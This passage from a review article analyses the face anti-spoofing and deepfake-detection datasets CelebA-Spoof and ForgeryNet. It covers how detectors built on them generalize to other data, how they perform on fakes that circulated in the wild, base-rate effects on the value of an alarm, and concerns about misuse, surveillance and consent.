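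Even Xception's 74.9% may overstate its ability to detect unfamiliar forgeries. StarGAN2 belonged to the "unfamiliar" family, but the identity-replaced images used for training included the stacked forgeries, which were made partly with StarGAN2. The team also trained networks on each of the 15 methods separately, tested them on all the others, and found that training on one method can help detect related ones. Networks trained on StarGAN2 did well on the two stacked methods and vice versa. Training on StyleGAN2 helped with DiscoFaceGAN, which builds on the same design. SC-FEGAN, the sketch-based editor, was the hardest for networks trained on other methods to detect.

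*Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem using DF40, a newer dataset, and again builds separate training sets for different families of forgery. It pairs every fake with the real image it came from and always puts both in the same batch, so that a network is less likely to rely on the person or the background.

In cross-dataset tests, both the footage and the forgery methods differ from those the detector was trained on. He and colleagues used three older datasets for these tests. FaceForensics++ has 1,000 real YouTube videos and several altered versions of each. The Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset (DFDC) has more than 100,000 clips made with 960 paid actors. They used the third, DeeperForensics-1.0, only for testing. The figures are again AUC.

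| Trained on | FaceForensics++ | DFDC (test set) | DeeperForensics-1.0 | ForgeryNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 99.4% | 62.2% | 85.4% | 63.8% |
| DFDC | 71.3% | 93.5% | 79.6% | 68.9% |
| ForgeryNet | 85.1% | 71.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

The model trained on FaceForensics++ was nearly perfect on that dataset and poor on ForgeryNet. Among models tested on a dataset they hadn't trained on, the one trained on ForgeryNet always did best, and He and colleagues take this as a sign of the dataset's "strong generality". That seems fair for FaceForensics++ and DeeperForensics-1.0. But its AUC on DFDC was about 70%, which means that it ranks a random real face as more suspicious than a random fake about three times in ten. The different people, cameras and lighting in DFDC probably account for part of the drop. New forgery methods can't explain all of it, because according to Ma and colleagues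 DFDC's makers used FSGAN and a version of StyleGAN, and ForgeryNet includes FSGAN and StyleGAN2.

### Compression, augmentation and F3-Net

Augmentation means altering the training pictures at random to make them more varied. He and colleagues trained Xception with three levels of it. Accuracy was 66.7% with almost none, 73.7% with a moderate set of random perturbations and 80.8% with a larger set. This 14-point gain is bigger than the gap between the best and worst of the eleven networks. Unless two detectors were trained with similar augmentation, the difference between their scores on ForgeryNet may therefore have little to do with their design.

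The size of the gain is a little surprising, since the training images already carried random perturbations. Xception had presumably memorised those particular perturbations, and applying new ones at each pass made that harder. The new ones also trained it on the kinds of damage in the test. SlowFast gained much less on videos, from 84.4% to 88.8%.

*Thinking in Frequency* (Qian, Yin and colleagues, 2020), with Shao as last author, had taken a different approach to the same difficulty the year before. The paper, presented at the same conference as CelebA-Spoof, introduced F3-Net, which looks for forgeries in an image's frequencies. Any picture is a sum of patterns of light and dark, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, calculates how much of each pattern a picture contains. JPEG and common video formats use the DCT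 to compress files, which introduces errors that can make the traces of a forgery hard to detect in the pixels. Qian and colleagues argue that those traces may still show up as an unusual distribution of frequencies.

F3-Net has two branches. One splits the whole image into three bands:

yᵢ = D⁻¹{D(x) ⊙ [fᵢ + σ(wᵢ)]}

Here x is the image, D is the DCT and D⁻¹ turns the result back into an image. The filter fᵢ keeps only one of three bands: the lowest sixteenth of the spectrum, the next sixteenth or the remaining seven eighths. The network learns wᵢ during training, and σ squeezes it to between −1 and 1, so the filter can strengthen or weaken particular frequencies. The output is three versions of the image, and a faint seam around the mouth may be easier to see in the one with only fine detail.

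The other branch slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image, two pixels at a time. At each position it applies the DCT and adds up the strength of the frequencies in six bands:

qᵢ = log₁₀ ‖D(p) ⊙ [hᵢ + σ(vᵢ)]‖₁

Here p is the patch inside the window, hᵢ selects the band and vᵢ is again learned. The six numbers from every position form a map, which shows where in the face the mix of coarse and fine detail is unusual. Each branch feeds an Xception network, and the two networks exchange information at two points.

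On FaceForensics++, F3-Net's advantage over plain Xception grew with compression, as Qian and colleagues had intended. F3-Net was 99.95% accurate on uncompressed videos, compared with 99.26% for Xception. The figures were 97.5% and 95.7% with light compression, and 90.4% and 86.9% with heavy compression.

On ForgeryNet, F3-Net lost almost all of its advantage over Xception, with an accuracy of 80.86% against 80.78%, although it has almost three times as many parameters. The ForgeryNet paper does not explain why. ForgeryNet's pictures have blur, noise and colour shifts as well as compression, often in combination, and these may disturb the frequencies in too many ways for F3-Net to learn a stable pattern. The heavy augmentation may also have made Xception better at handling damaged pictures, leaving less room for F3-Net to improve on it.

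*Spatial-Phase Shallow Learning* (2021) notes that F3-Net performs much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, and Ma and colleagues say that methods of this sort easily over-fit to the frequency patterns in their training data. That is plausible given the CelebA-Spoof contest, where measurements of coarse and fine detail could reveal which kind of camera had taken a picture. But over-fitting of this kind doesn't explain the result on ForgeryNet, where the training and validation images came from the same source. When the models were trained on one family of forgeries and tested on the other, F3-Net did slightly worse than Xception in one direction and slightly better in the other.

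### The 2021 challenge

He, Shao and others ran a public contest on ForgeryNet from July to September 2021. He and colleagues report 186 registered participants and 11 teams with valid entries. A team from Baidu won all three tracks, with AUCs of 0.969 on images and 0.950 on videos, and a score of 0.570 for finding forged segments. In the segment track, a team from State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, came second with 0.527, and one from the ride-hailing company DiDi came third with 0.070.

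Baidu's image score is well above the 91.0% AUC of the best network in the original paper, but the two were measured on different data. The organisers scored entries on a hidden test set, while the paper's figures come from the validation set. The organisers made the hidden set in the same way as the public one, but nobody has published the baseline networks' scores on it, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the data. Some of it may well come from Baidu's method. The team trained a ResNeSt-50 to sort images into the 16 classes, used more than 40 kinds of augmentation and added a branch that compares patches of the image with one another. They also gave the network whole images instead of cropped faces, mainly to save time.

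The rules on training data are also unclear. The contest page by He and colleagues forbids external data in the public phase but allows any freely available data, including pre-trained models, in the final phase. The report, however, says that teams could train only on ForgeryNet's training set.

The winner's segment score of 0.570 is even harder to interpret, because the report lists two measures, average precision and the average recall of a detector's top two proposals per video, without saying which one produced the ranking. The paper's simplest method scored 62.83 out of 100 on average precision and 25.83 on recall, so the winner did worse than that method if 0.570 is average precision, and more than twice as well if it is recall. Either way, the winner scored far below SlowFast with BMN, which reached 86.85 on average precision and 90.64 on recall.

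A time limit probably explains part of the shortfall. The contest page allowed 45 minutes on a single graphics processor for the final test. To be fast enough, Baidu's team sampled only 16 frames per video and treated each fake frame as the middle of a short fake segment. In a 160-frame video, that is one frame in every ten, so each end of a segment can be off by about five frames. If the true segment lasts 20 frames and the detector adds five at each end, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67, which fails at six of the paper's ten thresholds. The detector could also miss a nine-frame forgery that falls between two sampled frames.

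## Use in later research and relevance to misuse

### CelebA-Spoof as training data

Several anti-spoofing projects from 2025 and 2026 use CelebA-Spoof to train detectors and older, smaller datasets to test them. For *InstructFLIP*, Lin, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CelebA-Spoof alone and tested it on seven other datasets. They rewrote the labels as multiple-choice questions. One question is about the type of spoof, with "real face" and the ten spoof types as options. Three more are about the lighting, the surroundings and the camera quality.

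One branch of the network picks out image features that help with the first question, and another does the same for the other three. Each branch passes its features to a language model, which has to choose the right answer. When the answer is wrong, training adjusts the branch and leaves the language model unchanged. The two branches are meant to help the network separate signs of a spoof from effects of lighting and camera. The finished detector combines the two branches to classify the face as live or spoof, without needing the language model.

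The average HTER over the seven datasets was 12.7%, against 22.0% for a version trained without the questions. A version with ordinary classifiers in place of the language model reached 14.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the language model. This supports the idea behind AENet that detailed labels help a network tell live from spoof. A version that asked only about spoof type had an HTER of 14.3%, but one that asked about both spoof type and lighting had an HTER of 20.7%. The team does not explain why the lighting question did so much harm.

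The average also combines very different results across datasets. InstructFLIP's HTER was 1.5% on CASIA-MFSD, where AENet's was 11.9% in 2020, but 14.3% on Oulu-NPU and 30.3% on CASIA-SURF.

A detector trained on CelebA-Spoof can perform worse than one trained on older, smaller datasets. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, by Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026), uses a widely adopted test that leaves out CelebA-Spoof. Researchers train a detector on three of four older datasets (MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack, CASIA-MFSD and Oulu-NPU), test it on the fourth, and repeat this until each has been the test set. SSDG, a method from 2020, has an average HTER of 11.3% on this test. When Lin and colleagues retrained it on CelebA-Spoof alone, its average on the same four datasets was 21.8%. The comparison is a little unfair, because SSDG's designers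 meant it to learn from several datasets at once. Still, it suggests that three small datasets from different teams can be more useful for training than one large dataset.

Kartikey and Komninos (2026), in *On the Study of Biometric Spoofing Detection using Deep Learning*, also trained several networks on CelebA-Spoof and found that the networks did worse on MSU-MFSD than on CelebA-Spoof. The paper gives two conflicting sets of accuracies for MSU-MFSD, so the size of the decline is unclear. On CelebA-Spoof, their best network was 92% accurate and their worst was 79% accurate, which is hardly better than labeling every image a spoof.

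New mask materials also cause detection errors. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues bought 28 stretchable masks printed with faces and filmed 25 people wearing them. They tested four versions of each of five published detectors, with each version trained on a different three of four datasets, one of which was CelebA-Spoof. With the masks worn over the face, the average equal error rate ranged from 1.95% for the best detector to 17.41% for the worst. The worst detector's results varied widely between versions, so its success evidently depended on which three datasets it was trained on. The best detector's result is encouraging because CelebA-Spoof's own masks are paper. But an equal error rate uses a threshold chosen using the new masks, which a bank could not do.

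### ForgeryNet as a set of tasks

He and colleagues had used separate networks for ForgeryNet's four tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFD*, trained one network to do all four. It treats an image as a video with a single frame, so the same layers can process both. A set of 64 learned vectors then gathers information from those layers, and four small output modules turn it into four answers. The losses count equally:

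L = L(image) + L(altered pixels) + L(video) + L(segments)

Training on images made the network much better at classifying videos. In the smaller of two versions, adding images to the training raised accuracy on videos from 84.1% to 88.7%, and adding the other two tasks made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater visual variety of the images. This is plausible, since ForgeryNet's training images show 15 forgery methods and its videos only 8. Joint training also made the network better at detecting forged segments, but very slightly worse at marking altered pixels.

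The larger version of OmniFD was 81.9% accurate on ForgeryNet's images. ResNeSt-101 had reached 82.1% in the original ForgeryNet paper, so more than four years of new designs had not visibly improved accuracy on this task. The OmniFD paper also reports the best performance on all four tasks, which is wrong for locating forged segments. OmniFD's average precision on that task is 68.2, and the comparison omits SlowFast with BMN, which He and colleagues had reported at 86.85.

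Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *DDNet*, worked only on finding segments. A forged frame may be easier to recognise beside a genuine frame of the same scene, but the nearest genuine frame can be several seconds away. DDNet therefore connects the frames of a video in two ways. It links frames that look alike, however far apart they are, and it links neighbouring frames with a weight that falls as the time between them grows:

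weight(i, j) = exp(−|i − j|² / 2σ²)

Here i and j are the positions of two frames, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Each frame's features are then updated with those of the frames linked to it.

On one subset of ForgeryNet, DDNet had an average precision of 76.7% even when a predicted segment needed an overlap of 0.95 to count. On a second subset, with more evenly balanced classes, the figure was 57.4%. Zhao and colleagues then tested the ForgeryNet-trained network on TVIL, a dataset of videos from which software has removed objects. Average precision was 11.7% at a much looser overlap of 0.5, compared with 81.6% for a network trained on TVIL itself. An investigator could do little with a detector that scores 11.7%, but Zhao and colleagues call the transfer a success because the next best method scored only 3.0%. The test is also a poor guide to how DDNet would handle new face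 forgeries, because removing an object from a scene is a different kind of change from altering a face.

Researchers have also used both datasets to test general-purpose AI models that accept images. *Forensics-Bench* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) drew on them and many other collections for 63,292 multiple-choice questions about fakes. The best of 25 models answered 66.7% correctly. Models scored close to 100% on spoofs and below 55% on edited faces. But the spoof questions, which come from CelebA-Spoof, only ask whether a picture is fake, while some of the questions on edited faces ask which area was altered, so the gap in scores exaggerates how much easier spoofs are to recognise.

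### Fakes that neither dataset contains

ForgeryNet has no fully generated videos and no images from diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. *DF26* (2026) is a newer dataset of public-speaking videos from generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, with more than a thousand from each. A ForgeryNet forgery sits inside a real frame, so a detector can look for a seam or compare the face with its surroundings. In a generated video every pixel is synthetic, and there is no original to subtract from it to find which pixels changed.

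Forgers can now also alter a face during a live call. *The Deepfakes We Missed: We Built Detectors for a Threat That Didn't Arrive* (2026) cites the case of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. It also cites a South Korean education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers victimised by deepfakes within one year. Many of these fakes were sexual. Such pictures hurt the victim even when everybody knows they are fake, so better detectors would be only part of a remedy.

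In February 2026 the Bank of Italy warned of scams that used deepfake videos of its governor, Fabio Panetta, according to a Reuters report cited in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026).

An attacker may also feed a video into an online identity check in place of the camera's picture. Neither dataset fully covers this case. A detector trained on CelebA-Spoof is trained to detect paper, screens and masks in front of a camera, and this attack uses none of them. A detector trained on ForgeryNet may find traces of an altered face, but the video could be a genuine old recording of the account's owner. Both detectors could then pass it even if they classify the image correctly, because the deception is in presenting the recording as live. A full defence has to establish where the video came from as well as examine what it shows.

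### How detectors do on fakes that circulated

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of the material came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The researchers criticise ForgeryNet for its outdated techniques and for fakes that a person can spot, such as faces not centred on the head. The table shows how three public video detectors performed on their earlier test data and on the new collection.

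| Detector | AUC on earlier test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96% | 63% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% |
| StyleFlow | 95% | 51% |

The paper reports an average fall of 50% for video, but these figures average about 41%. Even the smaller fall is very bad, since a detector that drops from 95% to 51% is barely better than guessing.

Training on part of the new collection raised GenConViT's AUC to 82% and its accuracy to 75%, close to the 78% accuracy of the best commercial video tool. Chandra and colleagues conclude that companies may owe their advantage mainly to better training data. They also estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. That comparison favours the humans, who could search the web for the original, while the detectors had only the file.

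Some of the errors come from assumptions that face forgery datasets encourage. The untrained detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17% less accurate when the forger had changed something other than a face. They were also less accurate on diffusion-made videos, but training on similar examples recovered most of that loss.

Results on political fakes are similar. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had appeared on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best AUC among the academic and government detectors was 74.8% on images and 73.7% on videos. F3-Net, which Shao co-authored in 2020, had the highest accuracy of this group on images, at 89.4%, but about 86% of the images were fake, so a rule that calls everything fake would score about that much. When the team pooled the images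 and videos, F3-Net was the only detector in the group to beat that rule. However, its AUC was 71.5% on images and only 57.4% on videos.

Commercial tools were much better on images, and Reality Defender's reached an accuracy of 93.5%. On videos, all three commercial tools scored lower than they would have by labeling everything fake. Hive Moderation's tool had an error rate of 66%, which the paper's discussion describes as real videos mistaken for fakes. The numbers fit only the opposite error, with the tool missing 93 of the 141 fakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest AUC on videos, at 85.3%, but some of the general-purpose models could search online and may have found a fact-checker's article about a famous fake instead of detecting anything in the pixels.

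Detectors also struggle with newer fakes made in a laboratory. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%. *DF26* reports that detectors with high scores on older datasets often fail on unseen generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a set of AI-made images that had fooled people, on which leading detectors perform close to chance.

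### What an alarm is worth

A detector's accuracy on a test set with many fakes can be misleading when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans a million videos, 1 in 1,000 is fake, and the detector errs on 19% of real and fake videos alike. The 19% is borrowed from *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, in which Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retuned a simple public detector until it was 81% accurate on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The best commercial tool for video was slightly less accurate.

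The detector catches 810 of the 1,000 fakes. It also raises an alarm on 19% of the 999,000 real videos, which is 189,810 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

810 / (810 + 189,810) = 0.4%

or about 4 in 1,000. A fact-checker who looks only at suspicious clips is in a much better position. If half of those clips are fake, 81% of the same detector's alarms are right.

The kind of error matters as well. The best commercial image tool in Deepfake-Eval-2024 was 82% accurate, almost the same as the detector in the example, but its errors were mostly missed fakes. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Roughly six in ten images in the collection were fake, which implies that the tool wrongly flagged about 1% of the real ones. If 1 image in 1,000 were fake, about 7 in 100 flagged images would be fake. That is too few for a platform to delete posts automatically,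 but it could be enough to choose which ones a person should check.

### Helping forgers and strengthening surveillance

A forger can use a public dataset to train a detector, then adjust his fakes until the detector classifies them as real. Because of this risk, Chandra and colleagues release their collection only to people who work at research institutions or can show that they work on deepfake detection.

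Secrecy, however, makes it harder for outsiders to check detection tools. According to *Fit for Purpose?*, several companies advertise accuracies above 98% or 99%, while four of the tools the team tested scored below 65%. As outsiders, the team could discover this only because they had their own labelled fakes. For CelebA-Spoof and ForgeryNet, the case for openness is now stronger than the case for secrecy, since a forger in 2026 would learn little from fakes made in 2020 and more from testing new ones on a current commercial tool. Restricted access makes more sense for new collections, provided that independent auditors can use them.

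The objection to CelebA-Spoof is that anti-spoofing, which protects people's accounts from impostors, also makes face recognition more reliable, including for governments that use it to watch people. This objection carries some weight because SenseTime helped fund the dataset. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, alleging that a subsidiary had developed face recognition software that could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

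The allegation did not concern CelebA-Spoof. Anti-spoofing is of limited use for watching a crowd, because most people a street camera films are not pretending to be anyone else. It matters more at a checkpoint, where people present their faces to prove who they are. There it makes the system harder to cheat, both for thieves and for people trying to avoid persecution.

The people shown in these datasets had little say in how their images were used. CelebA-Spoof's terms of use allow only non-commercial research, but that limit is no substitute for the consent of the celebrities whose photographs were collected from the web. Most of ForgeryNet's source videos came from YouTube, and probably no one asked the speakers whether software could alter their faces. The actors in the other source videos had agreed to be recorded, but for datasets about emotion. Deepfake-Eval-2024 has a similar gap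 in consent, because TrueMedia.org's terms bound the person who uploaded a video, not the person shown in it.

Dataset creators can avoid some of these problems by paying volunteers, as was done for DFDC, or by using synthetic faces. Training on synthetic faces still reduces accuracy considerably. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector only on the synthetic dataset SynthASpoof, and its average HTER on the four older anti-spoofing datasets was 21.4%. InstructFLIP, trained only on CelebA-Spoof, averaged 7.6% on the same four, though some of that difference may come from the design of the networks.
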